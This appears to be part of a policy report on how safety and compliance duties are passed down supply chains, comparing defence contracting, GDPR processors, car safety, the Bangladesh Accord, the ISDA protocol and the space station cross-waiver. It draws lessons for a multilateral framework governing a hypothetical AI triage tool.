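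The clause also means that the Pentagon doesn't have to wait for incident reports to pass up the chain from company to company. A company at any tier that discovers a cyber incident has 72 hours to report it directly to the Pentagon, whose system gives the report a number. A subcontractor then passes that number to the company above it as soon as practicable, so that company knows an incident has occurred. In the triage chain, the host could likewise report a fault directly to a shared hub and send the integrator the report number.

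The Pentagon can change the required standard centrally. The clause originally referred to whichever edition of NIST SP 800-171 was in force when the Pentagon invited bids. ND-ISAC's *Class Deviation—Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* describes a later change that fixed the standard at Revision 2. Contractors therefore avoided a sudden change when NIST published Revision 3 in May 2024, but they still work to the older edition.

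### What auditors found when contractors vouched for themselves

For years, the Pentagon relied mostly on contractors' own assurances that they complied with security requirements. In 2019, its Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG) published *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks*. According to NDIA's *DoD OIG Releases Report on Audit of Contractor CUI Controls* (2019), the auditors selected 26 contractors but could evaluate only nine. Contractors had reported 248 cyber incidents between March 2015 and June 2018. The trade publication Inside Defense reported that contractors did not consistently use measures such as multi-factor authentication, and that the military services had no process for checking whether they did.

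A 2022 audit of ten research contractors found all of them in violation, according to CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, though missing a single requirement counts as a violation. The news site MeriTalk reported that four of the ten did not enforce multi-factor authentication or strong passwords, and three did not find and fix weaknesses promptly. The clause had required these measures since the end of 2017.

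These samples are far too small to give a compliance rate for 200,000 companies, but they show that a clause can reach a company intact and still change little. The earlier figure of 73% for the triage chain was only the chance that the words reached the hospital. If a hospital that received the rule followed it 60% of the time, the chance of both would be 44%.

The Pentagon introduced an assessment rule in 2020, but the Pentagon's inspector general warned in 2022 that it did not apply to existing contracts, including those the auditors had just reviewed. Weaknesses at those companies could therefore have gone undetected. An AI developer that adds an audit right only to new contracts could likewise miss weaknesses at companies with older ones.

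The Cyber AB (2026), the non-profit that accredits outside assessors for the Pentagon, reports that its own self-assessment was less rigorous than the outside assessment that followed. It explains that self-assessment fails because IT staff who report a gap to their managers risk looking as if they have done their job badly, so they have a reason to rate their own work generously. The Cyber AB depends on outside assessment for its existence and naturally favours it, but the government audits support the same conclusion.

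The threat of a lawsuit did not solve the problem either. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly misreports its security to win government money can face heavy damages. According to JD Supra, a legal commentary site, the inspector general supported five such investigations between 2022 and November 2023. That is few for an industry of this size, though the Justice Department may have pursued others without the inspector general's help.

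### Outside certification and its suspension

The Pentagon responded by creating the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020, which it simplified in 2024. CMMC mostly adds checks to duties contractors already have. The table draws on *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), an audit by GAO, Congress's spending watchdog, and on the current rules of the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself.

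| Level | Information the company handles | Security requirements | Planned check | Check at present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-public contract information | 15 | Self-assessment every year | The same |
| 2 | Sensitive unclassified information | 110 | Outside assessment every three years if the information is defence-related | Self-assessment every three years |
| 3 | The most critical unclassified information | 134 | Government assessment every three years | Suspended |

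The first phase began on 10 November 2025 and relied on self-assessment. Outside assessment was due to become widespread a year later, but on 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended that step and all later ones. Self-assessments and selected government checks remain. The law firm McGuireWoods (2026) stresses that the clause, its reporting deadline and the risk of a False Claims Act case are unchanged.

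ExecutiveGov puts the number of contractors that need Level 2 certification at about 80,000. The Cyber AB counted roughly 2,000 certificates in August 2026, or 2.5% of that number. This figure doesn't measure security, and many contractors had no reason to pay for an assessment before it became compulsory.

Assessors were scarce too. GAO counted 92 approved assessment firms and 633 certified assessors in December 2025. By August, The Cyber AB reported more than 110 firms and 1,100 assessors. Each assessment needs at least three assessors, so 1,100 could form about 370 teams. Renewing 80,000 certificates every three years would take about 26,700 assessments a year, or 73 per team. The Cyber AB expected to have enough capacity by the end of 2028.

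GAO had warned in March that the Pentagon had no plan for a shortage of assessors beyond granting waivers, and that frequent waivers could defeat the purpose of the programme. In an earlier audit, DoD OIG recommended that The Cyber AB check employment records to confirm that assessment firms employed the certified staff they relied on.

Cost was the other reason for the suspension. The Pentagon estimated that a small company would spend about $102,000 on its first Level 2 assessment, including about $31,000 for the assessor. The Small Business Administration put the total cost of compliance as high as $594,000. CSIS points out that the larger figures include security work that contractors should have done since 2017. Companies that never did this work, despite having promised to, therefore face the highest costs.

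Flow-down made the burden heavier than necessary. CSIS reports that prime contractors demanded Level 2 from small suppliers whose work did not require sensitive information, because the contractors were unsure whether they might share some later. The stricter term protects a prime contractor at someone else's expense. An integrator could impose a similar burden on small clinics by copying the strictest developer's policy into every contract, including contracts for tools that don't use that developer's model.

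In September, Harper's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had received more than 1,100 responses to its review, over half of them supporting the pause. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wanted to move away from checks that show a company's security on a single day. By late October, a task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

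Davies's complaint matters even more for AI, because models change often. If a developer updated its model every two months, a three-year certificate would cover 18 versions, of which the assessor would have examined one. Under CMMC, a company that significantly changes a certified system has to pay for a new full assessment. The Cyber AB argues that this discourages companies from improving their security, and proposes a "delta" assessment that covers only what has changed. For the triage tool, an assessor could test every new version on a fixed set of invented patients, including older women with chest pain. A full assessment would then be necessary only if the results changed or the tool gained a new function.

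### The same duties for every sub-processor

European data protection law focuses more on who is liable. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a *controller* decides why and how to use personal data, and a *processor* handles the data on the controller's behalf. A processor may hire a *sub-processor*, which may hire another. In the triage example, the hospital is the controller, the integrator is its processor and the host is a sub-processor. The developer is outside this chain if it never receives patients' notes.

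Article 28 requires a written contract at each step. A processor needs the controller's permission to hire a sub-processor. If the permission is general, the processor must tell the controller about each new sub-processor and give it a chance to object. The processor must also impose on the sub-processor "the same data protection obligations" it has accepted itself. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national privacy regulators, reads "the same" as the same in substance. A host may therefore use its own standard contract for thousands of customers, which the defence clause would not allow, but somebody has to compare that contract with the one between the controller and the processor to check that no obligation is missing.

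If the sub-processor fails, the first processor remains "fully liable" to the controller. When the host leaks patients' notes, the hospital can claim from the integrator without proving anything against a company it never dealt with. The integrator then has to recover the money from the host. This gives the integrator a strong reason to choose its host carefully, but only if it could afford to pay a claim. A start-up with one product and little insurance may promise full liability and go bankrupt at the first large claim.

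Unlike Article 28, the defence clause obliges a contractor to pass the duty on but does not expressly make it answer for every failure of a subcontractor that accepted the clause. Article 28 makes a company answer for a supplier it chose and can replace, whereas the indemnities that AI developers such as Anthropic require from integrators make the integrator answer for a paying customer.

### How far down a controller has to look

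Denmark's regulator asked the EDPB how much a controller must know about the companies below its processor. The board replied in October 2024 with *Opinion 22/2024*, which separates three tasks that people often confuse.

The controller must be able to identify every processor and sub-processor, and should have each one's name, address and contact person readily available, however long the chain and however low the risk. The first processor should supply these details and keep them current.

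The controller must also check that these companies offer sufficient guarantees of security. This duty applies at every tier, but how thorough the check must be depends on the risk. The controller can start with what its processor tells it and look further if the information seems incomplete or wrong. A hospital should check a company that stores patients' notes more thoroughly than one that sends appointment reminders without medical details.

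The board saw no general duty for the controller to ask for every agreement between processors and sub-processors, and left it to decide case by case whether it needs a copy. Otherwise, a hospital with 40 software suppliers, each using ten sub-processors, would have to review 400 contracts.

This division is sensible for AI as well. A list of names takes little work to compile, and the hospital would have learned from it which developer's model its triage tool contains. However, the opinion covers only companies that handle personal data, so a hospital that wants the developer on the list has to ask for it in the contract. The list should also give the model's version, since several models with different faults can share a name.

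### What regulators found

Twenty-two European privacy regulators jointly examined around 100 public bodies' use of cloud services in 2022. Their report, which the EDPB published in January 2023, described public bodies that struggled to negotiate with large providers and had little practical control over sub-processors. A right to object to a new sub-processor is weak if the only remedy is to leave the service, because a hospital, for example, can't move its records to another cloud in 30 days. The report did not measure what share of contracts complied.

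Even the European Commission failed to get adequate terms at first. In March 2024, the data protection supervisor for EU institutions found that the Commission's Microsoft 365 contract did not specify clearly enough which personal data Microsoft could collect and for what purposes. Applying the rules for EU institutions, which closely match the GDPR, it ordered the Commission to stop certain data transfers outside Europe. The supervisor closed the case in July 2025, after the Commission and Microsoft had changed the contract and restricted the transfers. A single hospital is unlikely to do better alone, since a buyer as large as the Commission needed a regulator's order.

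Regulators will fine a controller for failing to supervise its processors. In June 2025, Germany's federal regulator fined Vodafone €15 million for not properly checking the partner agencies that sold its contracts, some of whose staff had cheated customers. It fined the company another €30 million for weak login security.

Regulators can also penalise a processor directly. In March 2025, the UK's data protection regulator fined Advanced, a software supplier to the National Health Service, £3.07 million under the UK GDPR. Attackers had used an account without multi-factor authentication to take data on 79,404 people. The law requires processors to secure data, so the regulator did not need to rely on a contract to establish that duty. Usage restrictions on AI often lack this kind of legal backing.

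Both fines concern companies close to the controller, so they provide little evidence about sub-processors three or four contracts away, where the EDPB's list of names would matter most. Breaches also tend to be discovered because stolen data turn up for sale and attackers demand ransoms, whereas a triage tool that ranks patients slightly too low gives no comparable sign of failure.

### Dividing safety work in cars

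Cars are a better comparison for the triage tool's hidden faults than leaks of military or personal data are. A leak is usually someone's fault, but car parts can be dangerous in combination even when each works as its maker intended.

ISO 26262 is an international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. When a carmaker and a supplier develop such a system together, the standard requires a *development interface agreement*. The agreement names a safety manager at each company and states which analyses and tests each company will do, which results it will hand over, and who will review them. A supplier that passes work to another company makes a further agreement with it, so the division of work can continue down the supply chain.

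When a carmaker buys an electronic brake controller, it decides what must never happen, such as full braking on a motorway without cause, and how serious that would be. The supplier designs the controller to meet the resulting requirements and provides evidence that it does. The carmaker then tests the controller in the vehicle. The supplier must state any assumptions it made about the car, such as a minimum voltage, and the carmaker must confirm them. An AI developer could similarly list its assumptions, for example that notes will be complete and in English, and the integrator would have to confirm each one. That exchange would have revealed that the triage tool cut off long notes.

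The standard also requires an independent safety assessment for the most dangerous functions. The assessor must be independent of the department that did the work but can work for the same company, which makes the requirement stricter than self-assessment but weaker than external assessment.

Interface agreements are confidential, and no public audits like those in defence show how well companies keep them. Most of the public evidence about safety work divided between companies comes from recalls. ISO 26262 is also voluntary, although carmakers commonly require their suppliers to follow it.

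### The ignition switch that changed without a new number

General Motors began recalling cars in February 2014 because of a faulty ignition switch, and eventually recalled about 2.6 million. The key could slip out of position if a driver's knee knocked it or the key ring was heavy. This stalled the engine and cut power to the airbags, so they did not inflate in a crash. GM's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

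GM had specified how much force turning the key should take, and its supplier, Delphi, made the ignition switch. According to the lawyer Anton Valukas's investigation for GM's board, the GM engineer responsible approved the switch in 2002 although it did not meet that specification. Other GM engineers later learned that the cars stalled, but treated this as an inconvenience because they did not realise that the fault also disabled the airbags.

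In 2006, the same engineer approved a stronger switch, and the companies kept the old part number. GM's investigators noticed that the problem seemed to affect only older cars, but they could not explain why because their records showed the same part in older and newer cars. In 2013, an expert working for the family of a woman who had died in one of the cars found the difference by taking apart switches from different years.

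The design predates ISO 26262, which first appeared in 2011, so the case cannot show that the standard fails, but it does show which gaps an agreement has to close. The supplier's duty ended once its customer had approved the part, and nobody was responsible for analysing how a weak switch would affect the airbags. An interface agreement could have required someone to do that analysis and to report the failed measurement to a safety manager as well as to the engineer who wanted the part approved. A better agreement might still not have been enough, because Valukas found that people inside GM repeatedly failed to share or act on what they knew.

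AI companies can easily repeat the mistake with the part number. A developer may improve a model without renaming it, or a host may change its settings without telling anyone. If the chest-pain fault then disappears, the hospital cannot tell which past patients the fault affected. Every change that could alter an answer should therefore get a new version number, and the triage tool should store that number with each suggestion.

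Under US recall law, a carmaker must recall its vehicles even if a supplier made the faulty part. If several carmakers installed the part, the supplier must also report the defect to the regulator within five working days of determining that it affects safety. An interface agreement between two companies would not create this reporting duty, through which a carmaker can learn of the danger before it has seen an accident. A developer whose model is in ten triage tools is in the same position as that supplier, but when a fault appears in one of them, the AI incident laws described earlier do not require the developer to warn the other nine integrators.

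### Where AI differs

The three industries differ from AI in who has power and how the product changes. The last column assumes that the triage companies have agreed only to ordinary commercial contracts.

| | Defence data | Personal data | Cars | Triage tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the terms | The buyer | The law, with large suppliers writing the details | Usually the buyer | Usually the developer or host |
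| Who checks | The contractor, with some government checks | The customer, and a regulator in some cases | The supplier, the carmaker and an independent assessor | The integrator and hospital, as far as they can |
| Who answers for a lower tier | Mainly the company that failed | The first processor | The carmaker, towards the public | Depends on the contracts and the law |
| What follows a change | A full reassessment, under the suspended rules | Notice of a new sub-processor and a chance to object | A review of the effect on safety | Often only a notice |

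The Pentagon could insist on identical wording because its suppliers wanted the work. A leading AI developer would probably ignore an integrator that asked it to accept a clause "without alteration". Data protection is the closest match to AI, since hospitals and even the European Commission buy from suppliers larger than themselves. Data protection law gave these customers terms they could not have won by negotiating. Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act may do the same for technical help, but only for high-risk systems and perhaps only between direct partners.

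Strong developers can impose usage restrictions on thousands of integrators, as the Pentagon does on its contractors, but they have less reason to check compliance. The Pentagon loses its own secrets if a subcontractor has weak passwords. A developer may lose nothing if a hospital skips the nurse's review, and it loses revenue if it suspends an integrator. AI therefore needs outside assessors more than defence does. Many integrators could share one, as clothing brands shared factory inspectors under the Bangladesh Accord.

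The assessor would also need something definite to check. Any competent assessor can establish whether a login requires a second proof of identity, whether in a shipyard or a software firm. There is no agreed list of 110 measures that make an AI triage tool safe, and a tool that works in one hospital may fail in another with older patients. A common checklist modelled on the defence standard would work for security, record-keeping and incident reports. The tool's accuracy needs something closer to the carmakers' method, in which the companies write down what could go wrong with that particular product and who will test for it.

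## What multilateral instruments achieved in clothing, finance and space

In defence and data protection, a duty could formally extend to the end of a supply chain while companies did little to meet it. Clothing brands, financial firms and space agencies instead signed multilateral instruments, one in each sector, but all three instruments still relied partly on bilateral contracts.

### Codes of conduct and the collapse of Rana Plaza

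From the 1990s, activists pressed clothing brands to improve conditions in their suppliers' factories. Many brands responded by writing their own codes of conduct for suppliers and using their own auditors to check compliance. Ahlquist and Mosley (2020), in *Firm participation in voluntary regulatory initiatives*, review the research on such schemes and report that they typically fell short. Few schemes monitored the brands themselves, whose buyers could keep demanding low prices regardless of the code. A factory with several customers also had to satisfy several codes.

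Auditors had visited the Tazreen Fashions factory in Bangladesh weeks before a fire there killed at least 117 people in November 2012. A binding agreement already existed as an alternative to such audits, but only two companies, PVH and Tchibo, had signed it. According to the Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour rights group, Gap helped to draft the agreement and then announced it would rely on its own monitoring instead.

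On 24 April 2013, the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh, which was designed for offices but housed several garment factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Workers had reported worries about the structure, but the factory owners told them to go in anyway. Within weeks, 40 brands and retailers signed a five-year agreement with two global union federations and eight Bangladeshi unions.

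### What the brands owed

The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) created a steering committee with up to three seats each for brands and unions, and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. The committee appointed a safety inspector who could not work for a brand, a union or a factory. The committee could not interfere with inspections or the publication of reports unless there was clear evidence of incompetence or misconduct by the inspector.

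Suppose an inspector found that a factory locked its exits during shifts. The process would run as follows:

1. The inspector writes a report within two weeks and sends it to the factory's managers, the workers' representatives and the brands.
2. Within six weeks, the inspector publishes the report with any repair plan.
3. Every signatory that buys from the factory requires it to make the repairs by fixed dates.
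4. If the factory refuses, those brands warn it and finally stop buying from it.
5. If a brand keeps buying anyway, a union can complain to the steering committee, which has 21 days to decide by majority vote.
6. Either side can appeal to binding arbitration, and courts in the brand's home country can enforce the result.

The brands also had to pay for the inspections, in proportion to how much they bought from Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year each. They promised to negotiate prices that made repairs "financially feasible" for their main suppliers, or to help with loans or direct payments. Where it was commercially viable, they had to keep ordering at least as much from those suppliers for two years. This made it harder for a brand to avoid the cost of repairs by moving its orders elsewhere.

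The factories did not sign the Accord, so under the doctrine of privity the inspector's demands bound them only through their contracts with the brands. The Accord was therefore a multilateral framework for the brands that relied on flow-down clauses to reach the factories. Its reach was weakest among small factories that signatories were using without knowing it. NYU Stern (2017) estimated that the Accord and a rival scheme together covered about 63% of workers in Bangladesh's export garment factories.

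### Repairs under the Accord and the Alliance

The number of signatories rose to 220 by July 2015. *Binding Power* (Anner, 2018) reports that inspectors found 131,953 hazards in 1,621 factories, and that the factories had corrected 97,235 of them, or 74%. In 2013, 97% of the factories had gates that could trap workers inside, and almost all of these had fixed the problem by March 2018. Inspectors found 50 buildings so weak that workers had to leave them temporarily. The programme cost about $11 million a year, or roughly $6,800 per factory, excluding repairs.

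The work was slow. Almost five years after the Accord began, Anner found that 1,247 factories were behind schedule and 823 still had no adequate fire alarm.

Several large US retailers had refused to join. Boudreau's *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* attributes their refusal to the role of unions and the arbitration clause. The retailers formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, whose 29 members included Walmart, Gap and Target. It inspected factories and required repairs, but its members owed no duties to unions. The table compares the two schemes with the codes that preceded them.

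| | Codes of conduct | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the duties | Each brand | Brands and unions | Brands and retailers |
| Publication of inspection reports | Rare | Within six weeks | Not at first |
| Factory that refuses repairs | Each brand decides | Loses every signatory as a customer | Loses every member as a customer |
| Factories cut off | No common count | 96 by March 2018 | 179 by the end of 2018 |
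| Brand that breaks its promise | Bad publicity | Binding arbitration | Bad publicity, mainly |
| Repairs completed | No common count | Almost 90% of the hazards from first inspections, by late 2018 | 93%, by late 2018 |

The Accord's figure of almost 90% is higher than Anner's 74% partly because it counts only hazards found in the first round of inspections. The Alliance's figure comes from its final report, described in Just Style's *Bangladesh Alliance releases final factory safety report*. The two schemes counted repairs separately, so the small gap between their figures means little.

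Anner credits the Accord's success to its binding terms, its openness and the unions' power. The Alliance's record makes it hard to say how much arbitration added, because the Alliance cut off more factories than the Accord despite covering only 600 to 700, less than half as many. In both schemes, a factory that refused repairs lost many customers at once, a penalty no single brand could impose through its own code. But the Alliance was formed in response to the Accord, coordinated with it and shared some of its factories, so it might have done less without the Accord.

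### What the studies can show about cause

Repair counts show what factories did, but not what they would have done without the agreements. The best causal evidence comes from Boudreau's randomised trial of an Alliance programme that made factories run the joint worker-manager safety committees required by Bangladeshi law. The Alliance enforced this requirement at 41 factories first and at 43 others only after the study.

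Enforcement made the committees more active. An index of safety conditions and awareness improved slightly, by 0.16 standard deviations, and the share of workers who visited factory clinics fell by 15 to 16%. Wages and employment did not fall. Some months later, the treated factories still scored higher on safety, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. The gains were much larger in well-managed factories, and badly managed ones did not improve. Similarly, a strict AI safety duty might change little at a small clinic that has nobody to carry it out.

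The Alliance partly funded the trial but had no right to review or block the results. The trial tested committees, so it cannot show what the building inspections achieved.

Other studies are broader but separate causes less well. *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2020) compared garment workers with workers in industries where pay and conditions had previously followed similar trends. Working conditions improved by 0.45 standard deviations after the Rana Plaza collapse. Women's wages rose at first, but three years later they were an estimated 20% lower than expected. The study measures the combined effect of everything that followed the collapse, including a higher minimum wage, so neither result can be attributed to the Accord alone.

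*The Impact of Accord & Alliance Compliance Measures on RMG Firm Performance* (Hossain, Iqbal and Chowdhury, 2025) compared 179 participating garment firms with 143 others. Participation raised labour productivity but had no significant effect on profits or access to markets. That may explain why few factories had made the repairs voluntarily.

*Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff* gives the most critical estimate, concluding that the reaction to the disaster left Bangladesh with 28.3% fewer garment workers by 2017. Bossavie and colleagues saw no noticeable fall in total garment employment. Both could be right if the industry would otherwise have grown faster, but the first result depends heavily on how well the researchers estimated that growth.

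Deaths of garment workers from safety failures fell after the Rana Plaza collapse. The Clean Clothes Campaign told Devex, in *5 years after Rana Plaza, worker safety has improved*, that such failures had killed about 40 workers in the five years since. Fires alone had killed 414 between 2006 and 2009. The comparison has no control group, and disasters are rare enough that the numbers can vary widely by chance.

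The Clean Clothes Campaign also reported that factories under the Accord had completed 89% of their repairs, while at least 346 of 400 factories under government supervision had completed less than 20%. The group supported the Accord, and the government's factories probably had fewer large foreign customers to help or push them, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

### Who stayed out

Ahlquist and Mosley used US customs records to identify 1,356 businesses that imported clothing from Bangladesh. They could trace only 4% of the volume to Accord signatories and 13% to Alliance members. Publicly traded companies and companies with consumer brands were more likely to join. Businesses headquartered in the United States were 85% less likely than others to sign the Accord.

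These shares are minimums, because importers can hide their names in customs records. Boudreau describes the Alliance's members as accounting for most North American garment imports from Bangladesh, which is hard to reconcile with 13%. Many factories also served both members and outsiders. If one brand made a factory replace its wiring, the workers who sewed for other brands were also safer, at no cost to those brands.

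### Two arbitrations and the dispute over money

The unions used the arbitration clause against two brands in 2016. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) records that the tribunal accepted jurisdiction in September 2017 and kept the brands' names confidential. Both brands settled before any hearing on whether they had broken the Accord.

One brand agreed to pay $2.3 million, including $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories, or about $13,000 each. According to IndustriALL's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand* (2018), none of the brand's known suppliers had finished their repairs when the unions filed the case. One factory then went from about 50% to more than 90% complete within a year, though many others stayed near 50%. IndustriALL was one of the unions that brought the case, so this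 is one side's account. The two settlements show that brands took the threat of legal action seriously, but they produced no ruling on what "financially feasible" requires.

Factory managers interviewed for an LSE article complained about that promise. They said they had to pay for costly improvements without help, and none reported receiving a loan. Anner found that the price of Bangladeshi trousers exported to the United States had fallen by 13% since Rana Plaza, so brands were demanding safer factories while paying them less. An AI framework could repeat this problem by requiring integrators to retest every update while hosts raised their fees.

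The Bangladeshi government and factory owners also resisted a foreign body with so much power. In 2018, a court ordered the Accord to close by November, but the country's Supreme Court suspended the order. A national body, the RMG Sustainability Council, took over the inspections in 2020.

The brands' commitments continued under new agreements in 2018, 2021 and 2023, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. The International Accord reports that 300 brands had signed the current version by September 2026, and that it covers more than 2,000 factories and 3.4 million workers in Bangladesh and Pakistan. But IndustriALL reports that four brands, including Hugo Boss and LPP, declined to renew the agreement for Pakistan in 2026.

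### One letter that amends every contract

The Accord created new duties and a body to supervise them. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), a trade body, had a narrower problem. Its members trade derivatives, contracts whose payments depend on something else, such as an interest rate. Huge numbers of these contracts referred to LIBOR and similar benchmarks, known as IBORs, that were about to end. Each contract needed a *fallback*, a rate to use once its benchmark ended.

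Renegotiating the contracts one at a time would have taken years, so ISDA (2020) published the IBOR Fallbacks Protocol, which any firm could join by sending ISDA a short standard letter. The letter amends the firm's covered contracts with every other firm that has joined (Parker and Arnold, 2021, *ISDA 2020 IBOR Fallbacks Protocol*).

Suppose a bank, a pension fund and an insurer all have contracts with one another. The bank and the pension fund send their letters before the protocol takes effect on 25 January 2021. On that day, the contract between them changes, but their contracts with the insurer do not. If the insurer adheres in March, those contracts change too, with no further action by the bank or the pension fund.

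More than 12,000 parties had adhered by 25 January, according to JD Supra's *Key date reminder*. If each had contracts with 20 of the others, their 12,000 letters would have amended 120,000 relationships. If every pair had contracts, the letters would have amended about 72 million. Both totals are illustrative, because the number of letters does not show how many contracts changed.

The protocol avoided the holdout problem because it required no vote. A firm that refused to join kept its own contracts unchanged but could not stop others from amending theirs. Firms could not choose which products the protocol covered, but Fieldfisher's *The ISDA IBOR Protocol* notes that two firms could agree to exclude particular contracts. ISDA supplied templates for this, so a firm with an unusual contract could still join.

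ISDA also planned for firms' reluctance to go first. In a July 2020 letter to a European working group, it proposed that regulated firms and other important market participants adhere "in escrow" before the launch. Their commitment would be binding, but their names would stay off ISDA's website until launch day, when everyone could see that the leading firms had joined. Regulators also applied pressure. The governor of the Bank of England called adherence an important step in LIBOR's "endgame", as JD Supra reported at the launch.

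An AI protocol could add the same incident-reporting clause to many existing contracts. In the earlier illustrative market of 527 companies and 1,552 contracts, suppose every developer, host and integrator adhered, along with half of the deployers. Their 277 letters of adherence would amend 802 contracts: all 52 above the integrators and 750 of the 1,500 below. If the three hosts stayed out, none of those 52 would change, however many deployers joined.

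Such a protocol lets parties adopt common terms quickly, but the hospital would still have no contract with the triage model's developer. The method worked in finance partly because the contracts already shared ISDA's definitions, so one amendment fitted them all. AI companies each use their own wording, so their protocol would need to define an incident and state that its terms override conflicting ones.

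### A waiver that reaches every subcontractor

The International Space Station relies on both a multilateral agreement and a chain of contracts. In 1998, the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and the European partners agreed not to sue one another over most damage from their work on the station. Article 16 of the agreement, which Japan's space agency reproduces in *Cross-Waiver of Liability*, states that the aim is to encourage participation. Without the waiver, a small supplier might refuse to build a valve whose failure could destroy a laboratory worth far more than the company.

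Because of privity, a waiver among governments would not stop their contractors from suing. Article 16 therefore requires each partner to make its contractors, users and customers waive the same claims and require the same waiver from their own subcontractors "at any tier". For example, if a Japanese contractor's experiment leaks and ruins a European contractor's equipment, the European contractor cannot sue and bears its own loss, provided each partner has passed the waiver down.

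The agreement also covers a partner that fails to pass the waiver on to its contractors. Suppose the European partner leaves the waiver out of a contract, and the contractor sues the Japanese side and wins €5 million. The waiver does not protect the European partner from a claim for the damage this omission caused. Article 16 creates no new right to sue, so the Japanese side would still need a legal basis for its claim. Even so, each partner has a financial reason to check its contracts. An integrator in the AI supply chain lacks that reason if nobody can claim for a missing usage policy.

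Other exceptions preserve claims for wilful misconduct and claims by injured people or their families. US rules require NASA to "flow down" the waiver to its contractors, and also preserve claims that another party failed to do what it promised under the agreement.

The waiver's effectiveness is hard to measure, because an absence of lawsuits may only mean that no costly damage has occurred. The waiver is also easier to pass on than a safety duty. Each contractor that accepts it gives up some claims but gains protection from everyone else's, while an integrator that accepts a usage restriction gets no such protection in return.

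AI companies could exchange similar waivers for warnings. Suppose the developer warns every customer about the chest-pain fault, and the cause turns out to be one integrator's tool. The other integrators may have lost sales unnecessarily. If all of them had waived claims over warnings given in good faith, the developer would have less reason to hesitate to warn them. A waiver of all claims would go too far, because the developer would no longer have to reimburse an integrator for injuries the model caused, and would have less reason to prevent them.

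### Whether AI has the same conditions

The Accord came within weeks of the Rana Plaza disaster, and the ISDA protocol followed pressure from regulators. A disaster isn't always enough, since the Tazreen fire killed more than 100 people and led to no broad agreement. A faulty triage tool would probably harm patients one at a time in different hospitals, so it might never cause a comparable outcry.

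A regulator's deadline is a more realistic trigger for companies to adopt a standard agreement together. The EU AI Act will require written supplier agreements for uses such as triage from December 2027. If a good standard text existed by then, many companies would have a reason to adopt it. The regulator would not have to write it, just as ISDA, a trade association, drafted its own protocol.

AI also has few leading firms, at least among developers and hosts. But the firms that matter most in clothing are buyers who can choose among thousands of factories, whereas in AI they are mostly suppliers. A framework that starts with well-known developers may miss lesser-known integrators, just as the Accord missed importers without famous brands. Some benefits would still reach outsiders, because when a developer corrects its model for one member, other customers who use the new version also get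 the correction.

An independent inspector would be harder to copy. Anyone can see whether a factory has removed the lock from an exit, and the exit will probably stay unlocked for a while. A triage tool changes more often and is harder to judge, so inspectors might have to begin with its version records and confirmation times. The framework could copy the Accord's rule that nobody may block a report. It could also publish results for each tool without naming the hospitals that use it, much as the Accord published factory reports but kept each factory's links to particular brands confidential.

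Penalizing unsafe firms by cutting them off is the condition the AI supply chain is least likely to meet. A clothing brand that dropped an unsafe factory could usually order from another, so most of the loss fell on the factory. But an AI host that cuts off an unsafe integrator loses a paying customer, and hospitals using the integrator's product lose a tool they may depend on.

Arbitration works only if a member wants to bring a case. In the clothing industry, the unions did, and their lawyers worked for free. An AI framework made up only of developers, hosts and integrators might have no member willing to bring one, so hospitals or patients' organisations would need membership and a legal budget.

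The ISDA protocol worked without a penalty because firms that stayed out risked holding contracts with no workable interest rate. Sharing incident reports only with members would create a similar incentive to join. A duty to test would still need a penalty, because patients suffer most of the harm when a company skips a test.

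## Drafting a multilateral framework for AI

As of December 2026, no published agreement appears to bind developers, integrators and deployers to one another for the safety of an AI product, though companies may have signed private ones. Anyone drafting such a framework can borrow from instruments that cover part of the supply chain.

### The EU Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of rules that developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Some 26 companies were among the first to sign (Kroet, 2025). A later list, in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, has 21 names and no explanation for the difference. It includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta. xAI signed only the chapter on safety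 and security, so it must show in another way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules.

A developer joins the GPAI Code of Practice by emailing a signed form. In return, enforcement focuses on whether the developer follows the Code, according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). Signatories also belong to a task force, led by the AI Office, that coordinates guidance and research. The task force first met in January 2026, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model developers see EU launch task force* (2026).

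The most useful promise for the triage tool is access to information. The final text, Oliver, Bommasani, Peukert and colleagues' *Code of Practice* (2025), requires signatories to give integrators documentation about the model. If an integrator needs more information to understand the model's limits or comply with the Act, the developer must answer within 14 days unless circumstances are exceptional. The wording doesn't require a contract with the developer, so the integrator could write to it even after buying the model through a host. That partly fills the gap Schnurr found in Article 25(4). But 14 days is too long after a death, which the integrator must report to the authorities within ten days. A hospital that only uses the finished tool has no such right to information.

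Developers of the most advanced models have more duties, mainly to the AI Office. The safety chapter was drafted on the assumption that it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. Each must assess a model's risks before release, send the AI Office a report on the model, and report serious incidents. The deadlines for reporting incidents largely follow those in Article 73 of the Act, with an added five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. These developers must also make it easy for integrators and users to report incidents to them. The Code does not oblige integrators or users to report anything, because it binds only the companies that provide models.

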